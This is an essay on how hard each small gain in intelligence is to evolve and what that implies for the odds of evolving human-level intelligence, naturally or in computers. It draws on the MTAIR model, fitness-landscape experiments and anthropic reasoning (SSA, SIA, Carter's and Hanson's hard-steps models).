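# Are Small Gains in Intelligence Easy? What the Answer Implies for Evolving Human-Level Intelligence

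## The question and the model that poses it

Human-level intelligence has evolved on Earth at least once, in the line that led to *Homo sapiens*. Nobody knows how likely that was. Fossils and genomes record only one run of the process, so biologists cannot tell from them how many other starting points, habitats or selection pressures would have led to the same result. The likelihood depends a good deal on how hard it is to evolve each small further gain in intelligence. Many different histories should reach the human level if a slightly cleverer animal is usually a few mutations away and usually leaves more offspring, but few should if such gains are rare or seldom give the animal a net advantage.

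The same uncertainty faces anyone who wants to repeat the process in a computer. *AI-GAs* (2019), a proposal for algorithms that would generate general AI, describes Darwinian evolution as "the only existence proof we have of how to build general intelligence". The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that because blind evolution produced general intelligence, engineers probably can too, and before very long. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) found that this argument relies on a premise that needs its own support, namely that if evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was not hard for evolution.

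To show why, they described two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of incremental improvement runs from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, there is no such path, workable designs are rare, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life develops it. In both scenarios, every evolved civilization finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, because only such planets have anyone to observe it. This is called an observation selection effect. Philosophers disagree over whether the mere existence of humans is evidence about which scenario is true, so it helps to have separate evidence about how hard the individual gains are.

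In this debate, "evolving" can refer either to the biological history from the first neurons to humans or to an attempt to get a comparable result from evolutionary algorithms. These are programs that keep a population of candidate designs, score them, and copy the better ones with random changes. A gain that was hard in one process need not be hard in the other. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, much of natural selection went toward things unrelated to intelligence, such as the arms race between parasites and immune systems, while a programmer could select for intelligence directly, with tests of gradually rising difficulty. But animals already had a physically realistic world to evolve in, while a programmer has to compute one or find a simpler substitute that still works.

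### The terms

A marginal intelligence improvement is a small gain in general problem-solving ability over the level already reached. Such a gain is easy for an evolving population if the right variation is likely to arise and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A gain that requires only one mutation can therefore still fail to spread. A better brain can burn more energy or take longer to mature, and in a very deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from extra learning ability.

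Human-level intelligence is the ability to do, or quickly learn, almost all the cognitive work that humans do. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) note in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that the word "intelligence" has no standard definition. The idea of a single scale, with mice low down and humans higher up, is also disputed. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that general intelligence is an ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, rather than a unified capacity, and that a system can be superhuman at some of these goals and subhuman at others. On that view, "a small gain" means a change in a whole profile of abilities.

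Natural selection works as an uphill search on a fitness landscape, a map that gives each possible design a height according to its reproductive success. Mutation and recombination scatter offspring around their parents' position, the higher offspring leave more descendants, and over generations the population climbs. Because selection has no foresight, a population on a minor peak, where every small change leads down, tends to stay there even if there is a far higher peak across the valley. A viable path to human-level intelligence is a sequence of small changes, starting from simple nervous systems, along which selection in a given environment can carry a population.

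Some evolutionary steps may be so improbable that a population would normally run out of time before taking them. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) gives the usual definition of a hard step as an evolutionary change whose expected waiting time, if nothing else cut the wait short, is longer than the period for which the planet stays habitable. The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the idea in 1983 and offered two candidates, the origin of the genetic code and what he called "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". Later writers have added many more. Mills and colleagues, who propose that there were no hard steps, made a working list of the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, of oxygen-producing photosynthesis, of complex cells, of multicellular animals and of *Homo sapiens*. Only the origin of *Homo sapiens* came after the first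 neurons, so it is the only one of the five that falls within the evolution of intelligence from simple nervous systems.

Embodiment means having a real or simulated body that acts in a physical world and senses the results. People have long disagreed about whether intelligence can evolve without it. Those who think it cannot usually argue that understanding physical things requires handling them. Their opponents expect learning from several kinds of data at once, such as text and images, to be enough.

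Finally, *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (Ngo, 2020) contrasts two hypotheses. The easy paths hypothesis is that many environments would push a learning system towards general intelligence, while the hard paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare. Ngo leaned towards the hard paths hypothesis, partly because systems trained on chess, Go and StarCraft had become good at those games and little else. "Environment" here includes a savannah, a simulated world or a body of text. The hard paths hypothesis is more about the route to general intelligence than about how well a generally intelligent system would perform. It could be true even if a human-level mind would outperform everything else in most environments, as long as the changes that improved performance fastest from most starting points led only to narrow skills.

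### Difficult, and increasingly difficult

The map that connects these terms comes from the Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project, whose members set out to chart the disputed claims in debates about catastrophic risk from advanced AI and how those claims relate to one another. They built on a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah and included the hard paths hypothesis in their own map. David Manheim introduced the posts that present a preliminary version in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021), and a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in June 2022.

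MTAIR's members distinguish the claim that marginal improvements are difficult at the human level from the claim that they become steeply more difficult as intelligence rises. The two are easy to confuse. People in the debate have often taken the second to mean that the difficulty grows exponentially.

Suppose, for example, that intelligence increases in equal small steps, and that each step takes a population 100,000 generations. Gains are then difficult, but they don't become more difficult as intelligence increases. Now suppose that the first step takes 10 generations and each later step takes twice as long as the one before. The tenth step then takes 5,120 generations and the twentieth about 5.2 million. Steps are easier than in the first case through the fourteenth, and increasingly harder after that. To tell whether gains are hard for a human-level mind, someone who knows that difficulty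 doubles must also know which step such a mind has reached.

In the MTAIR model, the two claims have different implications. If gains are difficult around the human level, machines are unlikely to reach that level suddenly. If gains become steeply harder beyond it, an intelligence explosion (a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up their own improvement) is unlikely to follow. The part of the model that deals with evolution uses difficulty around the human level. But steepness also matters for evolution, because a population has to pass through every lower level of intelligence first.

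MTAIR's members did not treat the ease of gains as a free-standing guess. They drew on five areas that might serve as analogies: human evolution, machine learning, human culture and history, the history of AI, and the human brain. A naive Bayes classifier then combines the claims from these areas. In odds form the rule is

odds of "easy" after the evidence = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

where each L is the probability of one piece of evidence if gains are easy, divided by its probability if they are difficult. Suppose a uniform structure throughout the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, were twice as probable in a world of easy gains. Learning that the neocortex is uniform would then double the odds of "easy". What makes the classifier "naive" is the assumption that, once one knows whether gains are easy, the pieces of evidence are independent of one another.

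The method is attractive because it separates two kinds of doubt. Specialists may come to agree on whether intelligence rose faster and faster in the human line. It is much less certain how much the answer tells us about machines, which the classifier represents by the size of L.

### The arrows

The map consists of nodes, which stand for claims or quantities, and arrows between them. An arrow from one node to another means that learning about the first should change one's probability for the second, whether or not the first causes the second. In 2021 the project had mostly worked out which claims bear on which but had largely not yet asked experts for numbers, so the arrows below have a direction but no agreed strength.

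| If this is true | then this | becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Gains are easy around the human level | There was a hard step between the first neurons and humans | less likely |
| Gains are easy around the human level | Evolving intelligence depends on embodiment | less likely |
| Gains are easy around the human level | The hard paths hypothesis | less likely, even with the hard step and embodiment held fixed |
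| There was a hard step between the first neurons and humans | The hard paths hypothesis | more likely |
| Evolving intelligence depends on embodiment | The hard paths hypothesis | more likely |
| The hard paths hypothesis | A suitable training environment exists by a given date | less likely |

If there was a hard step after the first neurons, then the vast majority of planets that evolve animals with something like neurons never produce a technological species. This could be because Earth, or some period of its history, was unusual in ways that selected for intelligence, which is why a hard step counts in favour of hard paths. Easy gains around the human level would make such a barrier less likely. MTAIR's members regard the human brain as especially informative here, because if it looks like a scaled-up ordinary primate brain, that would suggest the last stretch to human-level intelligence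 needed no rare redesign.

The model links easy gains to embodiment mostly through a further claim, that minds can be compared by how general their intelligence is. If they can't, intelligence exists only relative to particular tasks, and a system meant to reason about the physical world would probably need to develop its faculties by acting in that world or a close replica. If minds do differ in general ability, and small changes can raise it, a system is more likely to acquire that ability without a body.

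If human-level intelligence requires embodiment, it could evolve only in environments where the evolving systems have bodies, and among simulated worlds perhaps only in those with certain key features. Some proponents make the weaker claim that a body is necessary in practice, though not in principle, because environments without bodies tend to lack the complexity that selects for intelligence. This weaker claim has much the same effect on the hard paths hypothesis.

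The model also has a direct arrow from easy gains to hard paths. Even if there was no hard step and intelligence needs no body, most environments might still fail to produce human-level intelligence. For example, some researchers have argued that a learning system needs a curriculum, a series of tasks in a well-chosen order, and few environments supply one on their own. MTAIR's members therefore reason that the harder gains are around the human level, the less likely any one environment or dataset is to lead all the way to that level.

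From the hard paths hypothesis the map goes on to dates. To evolve human-level intelligence in a computer, a project needs enough hardware and a suitable environment or dataset, and the model puts success at the first date on which both exist. The hypothesis governs the environment. For the hardware, the model uses an evolutionary anchor, an estimate of the computation needed to repeat the evolution of human-level intelligence:

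anchor = (computation in brains + computation to simulate surroundings) × luck factor ÷ speed-up factor

The speed-up factor accounts for engineers being more efficient than nature, by using smaller populations, fewer generations, or short tests in place of whole lifetimes. The hard step enters the model a second time through the luck factor, which is roughly the number of Earth-like planets that get as far as something like a Precambrian jellyfish for each one that produces a technological species. The luck factor equals 1 if there was no hard step. It also equals 1 if the only difficulty was Earth's unusual environment, since engineers would then have to find the right environment, which the hard paths hypothesis already covers. If evolution needed luck even on an Earth-like planet, the factor is greater than 1 and more computation is required.

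MTAIR's members gave the hypothesis the same role for deep learning, the training of large neural networks, where it determines how soon anyone can assemble the right data. In the map's terms, someone who expects human-level AI soon after computers match the brain's processing power is answering "no" to hard paths. Someone who thinks current methods will never get there may be answering with a strong "yes", meaning that the methods would work given the right data or environment, but nobody will assemble it. Or they may think the data is fine and that evolution was astronomically lucky, in which case their disagreement is about the luck factor.

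## Theory: how the difficulty of each gain changes the number of paths

Shulman and Bostrom's two scenarios, Non-hard Intelligence and Hard Intelligence, each combine a claim about how common workable designs are with a claim about whether small improvements connect them. But either claim can be true without the other. Workable designs could be a tiny fraction of all possible designs and still form a chain, each a mutation or two from the next. They could also be common but scattered, so that a lineage with one of them would have to get worse before it could reach a better one.

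For an evolving population, the chain matters far more than the fraction. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. Suppose, for illustration, that a design for intelligence required 133 correct yes-or-no choices, and that an animal gained nothing until all of them were correct. There are about 10⁴⁰ ways to make 133 such choices, so even on Baum's higher figure, there have been only about enough creatures to try each combination once. With fifty more choices, success would be extremely unlikely. But if each correct choice helped on its own, selection could establish them one at a time, in 133 steps.

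### What makes a gain difficult

A small gain can be difficult because the right variant seldom arises, because its harms to the animal outweigh its benefits, or because worse designs would have to evolve first. Someone who says gains in intelligence are hard could mean any of these, and they have different implications for the number of paths.

Take rarity first. In a population of constant size whose members carry one copy of each gene, a textbook approximation gives

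expected wait in generations ≈ 1 ÷ (N × μ × 2s)

where N is the number of individuals, μ is the chance that a newborn carries the new mutation, and s is the mutation's reproductive advantage. The factor 2s is roughly the chance that a new mutation survives its first generations, when so few individuals carry it that an accident could wipe it out. With a million individuals, a mutation rate of one in a billion and an advantage of 1%, the expected wait is 50,000 generations. Ten times as many individuals would cut it to 5,000.

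More time or a larger population can make up for a gain being rare, but only up to a point. The planet may not stay habitable long enough, in which case the gain is a hard step. The wait can also grow so fast that a larger population hardly helps. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) studied how long a population takes to find a genetic sequence with a new function. They found that on many fitness landscapes this time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even where broad slopes of rising fitness surround the target. If each extra letter multiplied the wait by 1.1, a hundred extra letters would make it about 14,000 times as long, and two hundred about 190 million times. A population ten times as large would make up for only 24 extra letters.

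More time and a larger population don't help if a variant lowers reproductive success overall. In that case s is negative, and a larger population just produces more carriers for selection to remove. The population needs an environment where the same variant raises reproductive success, for example one with richer food, longer lives or problems that reward learning. Shulman and Bostrom add that where selection for intelligence is weak, each improvement spreads slowly, so selection gets fewer opportunities to favour later improvements that build on it. A programmer can avoid much of this, since a simulated brain doesn't have to share energy with a gut unless the programmer builds in that constraint.

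Whether evolution must pass through worse designs depends on how mutations interact. A mutation shows sign epistasis when it helps in the presence of some genes and harms in the presence of others. In their review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) report that, neutral mutations aside, a landscape can have several peaks only if some pairs of mutations each reverse the other's effect. For instance, two mutations might each be harmful alone but helpful together.

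A population can cross such a valley without most of its members becoming less fit. A harmful single mutant may persist at low frequency long enough to produce a double mutant that is fitter than the original type and spreads. This process is called stochastic tunnelling. If the first mutation carries a disadvantage d, its lineage will include about 1/d individuals before it dies out, and one of them has to acquire the second mutation. The wait is therefore roughly d/μ times as long as for a single helpful mutation. If d is 1% and the other numbers are as before, it is ten million times as long, or 500 billion generations.

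Larger populations produce more double mutants, but small ones are more likely to pass through worse designs by chance. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Servajean and Bitbol, who found that the first peak a population reached was often highest, on average, at intermediate population sizes. Sexual reproduction speeds the climb to a nearby peak by bringing good mutations together, but once most of the population has reached that peak, it breaks up the rare combinations that could lead away from it.

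The other way to cross a valley between two designs is to go around it, which may be possible through a gene, or a version of a gene, that nobody included in the map. Srivastava and colleagues call such routes extra-dimensional bypasses. Brains can vary in so many respects that bypasses may be plentiful, so a few blocked steps don't establish an absolute barrier. But in one family of model landscapes, giving each gene more possible versions increased the number of uphill paths to the highest peak while making populations less likely to end up there, because paths to other destinations multiplied faster.

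### Paths in one environment, and environments with a path

All of this concerns paths within one environment, whereas the hard paths hypothesis is about the share of environments that have any path at all. An environment could contain a million paths to human-level intelligence even if only one in a billion environments had any. Or nearly every environment could contain a single narrow path that populations usually miss. The number and width of paths determine how much luck a population needs in a suitable environment, but not how often a planet or a programmer's simulated world is suitable.

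A toy calculation shows how strongly the difficulty of each gain can affect that share, though nobody has measured the inputs. Suppose that human-level intelligence requires 20 successive gains, and that any given environment rewards each gain (meaning its benefits outweigh its drawbacks) with probability q, independently of the others. The share of environments that reward all 20 is then q²⁰. The first three rows below assume independence, and the last two do not.

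| Chance that an environment rewards each gain | Share that reward all 20 | Average number of environments to try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 1,250 |
| 0.95 for the first 15 gains, 0.5 for the last 5 | 1.4% | 69 |
| 0.95 in half of environments, 0.45 in the other half | 18% | 6 |
| 0.7 overall, but each environment rewards all 20 gains or none | 70% | 1.4 |

When q falls from 0.95 to 0.7, most environments still reward any particular gain, but suitable environments become about 450 times rarer, because one unrewarded gain anywhere in the sequence is enough to stop the climb. In the third row, gains are easy at first and become hard near the human level. Only the last five gains, a quarter of the sequence, are hard, but they cut the share of suitable environments by a factor of 25. If the third row is accurate, many environments could produce something like a crow or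 a monkey, but few would go on to produce anything like a human.

The fourth row has the same average q as the second, 0.7, but its share is over 200 times larger because some of its environments are more likely than others to reward each gain. An environment with long lives and varied problems, for example, might reward the fifth, tenth and twentieth gains for much the same reason, so if it rewards one, it is more likely to reward the others. When environments differ in this way, multiplying the average chances understates how many have a complete path. The last row shows the most extreme case.

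The independence assumption seems to me the weakest point of any argument for hard paths that multiplies many uncertain steps, so it deserves more scrutiny than the value of q. But correlation can also make complete paths rarer. A dangerous environment might reward quick reactions early in the sequence but later penalize the long childhood that learning requires. If the environments that reward gain 5 are exactly those that don't reward gain 15, no environment has a complete path, however common each reward is by itself. Even with favourable correlation, the share of environments with a complete path can't exceed the share that rewards the least rewarded gain. If only one environment in a million rewards gain 18, at most one in a million rewards every gain.

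An environment is more likely to reward every gain if the gains have substitutes. Suppose each of the 20 gains could take either of two forms, and an environment rewards each form with probability 0.7, independently. The chance that it rewards at least one form of a given gain is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, so the chance that it rewards all 20 gains is 0.91²⁰, or about 15%, compared with 0.08% if each gain has only one form. The same calculation applies if each gain has one form but there are two habitats and animals can move between them. A programmer can also change the environment at every stage, for example by setting tests of rising difficulty. Experiments with self-copying computer programs have rewarded intermediate steps.

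"The share of environments" could mean the share of Earth-like planets, of all worlds that somebody could simulate, or of the training set-ups that competent researchers would try. Shulman and Bostrom expect that an environment built to favour abstract reasoning over fast instinct would evolve intelligence more efficiently than the one that most closely resembles nature. Someone who accepts this can believe both that nearly all natural environments fail and that researchers would soon find an artificial one that works.

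It also weakens the inference from easy gains to easy paths. If gains were easy for human ancestors, they were easy in one environment, which had to contain a complete path to human-level intelligence for anyone to ask the question. Easy gains there suggest that the designs lie close together. Whether other environments would reward the same designs depends on how far their benefits and drawbacks were specific to Earth.

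### Measured fitness landscapes

Biologists have never measured a fitness landscape for intelligence, but they have measured some for small pieces of genes. In 2006 Weinreich and colleagues published an experiment on an *E. coli* gene for β-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks down certain antibiotics. Five mutations together give the bacterium strong resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime. The group made all 2⁵ = 32 combinations and measured the resistance of each. A population could acquire the mutations in 5! = 120 orders, but according to Srivastava and colleagues, resistance rose at every step in only 18 of them. *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, a later paper that discusses the experiment, reports that only one of the five mutations increased resistance with all 16 combinations of the other four.

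People can read 18 open orders out of 120 as a sign of difficulty or of ease. Interactions between five mutations blocked 85% of the orders, but a population needs only one of the 18 that remained. The experiment can't show how common such peaks are, because the researchers began with a combination already known to work well. Studies of human ancestry have the same limitation.

Related experiments bear more directly on the share of environments. The review *Antibiotics as selectors and accelerators of diversity in the mechanisms of resistance* describes similar work on another β-lactamase, CTX-M, which could evolve the highest level of resistance only when the antibiotics cefotaxime and ceftazidime were present together. The same mutations in the same enzyme formed a path in that environment but not in the others. *Designing Antibiotic Cycling Strategies by Determining and Understanding Local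 Adaptive Landscapes* studied two naturally evolved resistance genes, each four mutations from its ancestor, and tested every combination of those mutations against 15 antibiotics. Mutations that helped in some genetic backgrounds and environments did not help in all of them.

Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, mapped a far larger landscape. They edited nine DNA letters in the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. With four options for each letter, there are 4⁹ = 262,144 possible variants. The team grew the mutants together in a low dose of trimethoprim and sequenced their DNA before and after, which gave fitness estimates for 99.7% of the variants. In about 93% of these, the enzyme didn't work.

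The landscape had 514 peaks, of which only 74 were high. Papkou and colleagues simulated a million uphill walks from random starting points, and 76.5% ended on a high peak. They then simulated 2,600 whole populations, with competing mutants and realistic mutation rates. Within 100,000 generations, 73% had reached a high peak, typically after about 5,000. On the classical view, most populations should have got stuck on a low peak.

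So many populations could succeed on such rough ground because the high peaks largely shared one enormous catchment area. More than two thirds of all variants had an uphill route to a typical high peak, while only 28 variants had one to a typical low peak. Papkou and colleagues found that the proportion of shortest paths that ran uphill all the way fell from 86% at two mutations from a high peak to 21% at five and 1% at nine. But the number of possible orders for the mutations grows faster than this proportion falls. In a landscape with no missing variants, five mutations can occur in 120 orders, of which 21% is about 25 routes, and nine can occur in 362,880, of which 1% is about 3,600. A path picked at random therefore becomes more likely to fail as it gets longer, even though the number of paths that work can rise.

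The number of peaks is therefore a poor guide to how easily a population can climb. Theorists have also found that smoother model landscapes can be harder to cross. Srivastava and colleagues describe landscapes in which each gene interacts with only a few others. These landscapes have relatively few peaks, but small groups of genes form blockages that changes to other genes cannot remove, and over long distances these blockages cut off every uphill path. By contrast, in a landscape with completely random fitness values and four possible letters at each site, a population can reach the average peak from about half of all starting points.

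They propose measuring outcomes instead, with a quantity they call navigational ruggedness:

R = 1 − sum over all peaks of (chance of reaching the peak × its fitness relative to the highest peak)

Suppose populations reach the highest peak 75% of the time and otherwise end on one that is 40% as high. Then R = 1 − (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4) = 0.15. A landscape with hundreds of peaks can still have a low R if populations rarely stop on the low ones. For intelligence, the equivalent would be to ask how far populations usually get rather than how many dead ends exist.

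### From enzymes to brains

Results from proteins are weak evidence about how brains evolve. Papkou and colleagues note that even their landscape covers only a small segment of one gene, and that the choice of segment can affect the result. In both main experiments, the environment was simple and constant, one trait accounted for almost all of fitness, and the target was at most nine mutations away. *E. coli* also has an effective population of more than 100 million, while large animals have far fewer individuals in which rare variants can arise or lineages can tunnel through fitness valleys.

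Genes shape a brain indirectly, by influencing how cells divide, migrate and connect, and much of the result depends on learning. A change that improves memory may slow growth or raise the demand for food. Its value also depends on what other animals are doing, so the fitness landscape changes as populations evolve. The genome can also change size as genes are duplicated or lost, which alters the set of available steps. Some of these factors probably make gains harder and others easier, but I don't know of a way to calculate their combined effect.

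One result in Srivastava and colleagues' review gives a reason to doubt that evolving bodies will follow an uphill path just because one exists. In Biomorphs, a computer model, a few genes control the development of two-dimensional figures. When fitness depended on resemblance to a target figure, uphill paths to the target usually existed, but very few simulated populations reached it. About 68% stopped on a local peak, and the other 32% wandered for over a million steps among different genotypes that produced equally fit figures. Biomorphs are nothing like brains, but they include a simple form of development, which the enzyme experiments bypass.

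### Landscapes where the climb never ends

Even a population that never gets stuck could keep climbing and never reach the peak. In *Computational complexity as an ultimate constraint on evolution* (2019), the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev constructed landscapes with a single peak and no valleys, on which a population that always takes the best available mutation needs an astronomical number of steps. Srivastava and colleagues report that on one of these landscapes, which involved just 120 genes, a population completing one selective sweep every second would need longer than the age of the universe to reach the peak.

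*Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) gives an earlier proof for a more familiar type of landscape, the NK model, in which the contribution of each of N genes depends on K others. When K is 2 or more, some of these landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long, so evolution can't find a short path even by luck. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no evolutionary process could quickly reach even a local peak on all NK landscapes with K = 2.

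These are worst cases, and some landscapes provably avoid them. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) proves that a population always reaches a local peak in few moves, whichever uphill moves it makes, if the gene interactions that can reverse a mutation's effect form a tree (a network without loops). Nobody knows which kind of landscape fits the genes that affect brains. Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about nature from Kaznatcheev's 2019 results, because the models drastically simplify evolution and it is unknown whether such landscapes exist outside mathematics.

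Even taken at face value, the results are less of a problem for the evolution of intelligence than they first appear, because human-level intelligence doesn't have to be a peak. A population could pass through it while climbing toward a peak it never reaches. On Kaznatcheev's landscapes a helpful mutation is always available until the peak, so in one sense each further gain is easy. But the gains may be too small to add up to human-level intelligence in the time available, and the claim that "marginal improvements are easy" doesn't specify how large they are.

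### Combining the evidence

Nobody can measure the relevant landscape, so MTAIR's members rely on indirect clues, which their naive Bayes classifier combines by multiplying odds. Suppose there are five clues, each twice as probable if gains are easy as if they are difficult. Starting from even odds, the classifier gives odds of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1 that gains are easy, or a probability of 97%.

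That is correct only if the classifier's independence assumption holds, and some of the clues in the MTAIR model clearly violate it. Three examples are that the neocortex has a uniform structure, that the number of neurons in the cortex strongly predicts intelligence, and that the human genome is too small to specify a complicated brain. If all three are true, the reason might be that brains repeat a simple circuit many times. Someone who already knew this would learn little more from each clue. In the extreme case where five clues all reflect one fact, the odds should be 2 to 1, or 67%.

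Real clues will usually fall in between. The exact rule is to multiply the factor for the first clue by the factor for the second given the first, and so on. If the first clue doubles the odds and each of the next four raises them by only 20% once the earlier ones are known, the result is about 4 to 1, or 81%. A researcher who can't estimate all these factors can at least group clues that probably share a cause and give each group one factor. The model still lacked most of its numbers in 2021, so this is mainly a warning about how to choose them.

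Wrongly assuming independence biases the two halves of the argument differently. If some environments generally reward gains in intelligence more than others do, treating the rewards for different gains as independent makes complete paths seem rarer than they are. Treating overlapping clues as independent makes whichever conclusion they favour seem too certain. Someone who made both mistakes might become very confident that gains are easy and, in a separate calculation, that hardly any environment leads to human-level intelligence.

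Some clues have a factor of 1 and should not change the odds. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, a rule that tells observers to reason as if they were a random sample of all observers, any innovation that intelligence requires is such a clue, because of the observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom contrast this with echolocation, which human-level intelligence doesn't require. Suppose we initially thought it equally likely that echolocation occurs on 1% or on 100% of planets with comparable observers. Finding it on Earth would make the 100% figure 100 times as likely as the 1% figure. They therefore look at abilities that evolved outside the human line, and at when the necessary steps took place, to learn whether gains are easy.

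## What the timing of evolution can show

Whether the existence of humans is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on how one allows for the observation selection effect. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, explained the effect with the example of a barn that is losing wheat. Someone who suspects either mice or rats sets a trap and catches a mouse. If the trap is too small to hold a rat, the catch is little evidence that mice are to blame, because the trap would almost certainly have caught a mouse in either case. In the same way, the first inhabited planet that humans could study was bound to be their own, however rare such planets are.

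### The Self-Sampling and Self-Indication Assumptions

Shulman and Bostrom use a thought experiment to compare philosophers' two leading rules for such cases. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into the other rooms. One of these people knows all this and then learns that her room is among the first ten. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

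Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she reasons as if she were a random member of a reference class, here everyone created as a result of the toss. Before she learns her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people are. Learning that her room is one of those ten therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101.

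Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), she should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things equal. There are 100 times as many people if the coin lands tails, so she starts out thinking tails 100 times as likely as heads. Her room number is then evidence for heads by the same factor, so she ends up at even odds.

The same reasoning applies if planets replace the rooms. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, SSA gives the existence of humans no weight as evidence against Hard Intelligence, while SIA gives it enormous weight. Non-hard Intelligence would produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, so SIA multiplies its odds against Hard Intelligence by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as non-hard Intelligence, a follower of SIA should still bet ten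 billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

However, SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, because it counts only observers whose situation matches ours. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, in a galaxy with no visible aliens. If intelligence usually evolved fast, fewer civilizations would appear so late. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not nearly as rare as in Hard Intelligence. A moderately hard step is therefore possible even under SIA, the rule that most favours easy evolution.

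SIA also implies that anyone who gives any probability above zero to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it is real. Many people find this hard to accept. Those who reject SIA for this reason need evidence from the history of life, and under SSA the dates in that history can provide some.

### Carter's coincidence

Evolution on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilization. Carter used the Sun's stable lifetime, about 10 billion years, as the upper limit on this time. He found it remarkable that the two figures are so close, since one depends on the complexity of living things and the other on the physics of stars.

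If the Sun never changed, such evolution might take far less than the Sun's actual lifetime on average, far more, or about the same. Nobody knows which, but Carter thought "about the same" unlikely from the start. For example, if the average could be anything from a million to 10²⁰ years, with each tenfold range equally likely, the range from 1 to 10 billion years would have a probability of only 1 in 14, or 7%. If the average were far less than the Sun's lifetime, humans should have appeared long ago. If it were far more, such evolution would fail on nearly all planets, but the rare successes would come within the available time, with no reason to come very early. Carter concluded that the average is probably far more than the Sun's lifetime and that civilizations are exceedingly rare.

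This conclusion depends on the assumption that the pace of evolution is not tied to the planet. Carter wrote that it was hard to think of a reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. If the Earth delayed evolution for billions of years, the coincidence is much less surprising, and no luck is needed to explain it.

Carter also estimated how fast evolution could go if selection always pushed in one direction. With a reproductive advantage of about 1%, major changes could take a few thousand generations, which for humans is less than 100,000 years. By that measure, evolution took tens of thousands of times longer than necessary. He attributed the delay to selection favoring whatever helps at the moment while conditions keep changing. If so, the Earth lacked steady selection for intelligence rather than useful mutations. But Carter's estimate treats mutations as independent of one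 another, so it doesn't apply where a population has to go through worse designs to reach a better one.

### Why all hard steps look equally hard

In *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson studied how a series of hard steps would look to those who came after it. He imagined someone picking five locks by trial and error, without remembering which combinations had failed. The locks have one to five dials, with ten numbers on each, so the expected times to open them are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The lock-picker has one hour to open all five, and we hear only about successes.

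In successful runs, the two easiest locks take about as long as usual. The third takes 0.20 hours on average, and the last two take 0.24 hours each, which is also the average time left over at the end. A lock with an expected time of a million years would take about as long as the last two in these runs, because we only see runs in which it opened within the hour.

The same reasoning gives a formula for evolution. Suppose that intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order, and that their expected waits, τ₁ to τₙ, are all much longer than the habitable time T. Each step has a small, constant chance of happening in any given year once the previous step is complete. The chance of completing all of them by time t is then approximately

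tⁿ ÷ (n! × τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ)

Each step contributes a factor of t/τ, and the division by n! allows for the fact that only one of the n! possible orders will do. To find out when success comes on planets where it comes at all, divide this expression by the same one with T in place of t. The waits and the n! cancel, leaving

chance of finishing by time t, given success within T = (t/T)ⁿ

We can use dates to put a limit on the number of hard steps, but not to tell how hard any of them was. A single step with an expected wait of about 10¹⁰¹⁰ years would make intelligence as rare as it is in Hard Intelligence, yet the dates would be the same as if the expected wait were 100 billion years.

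Hanson assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for another 1.1 billion years. If 4.4 billion of 5.5 billion habitable years have passed, then among planets where all seven hard steps are completed, 21% (0.8⁷) would complete them this early. The other figures below are calculated from the same model. The last two columns apply if the last hard step has only just happened, so that each of the other steps is equally likely to fall at any date in the preceding 4.4 billion years.

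| Hard steps | Chance of finishing this early | Average time left at the end (billion years) | Chance that another fell in the last 6 million years | Chance that another fell in the last 600 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 | – | – |
| 2 | 64% | 1.8 | 0.1% | 14% |
| 3 | 51% | 1.4 | 0.3% | 25% |
| 7 | 21% | 0.7 | 0.8% | 59% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.3 | 2.6% | 94% |
| 50 | 0.001% | 0.1 | 6.5% | 99.9% |

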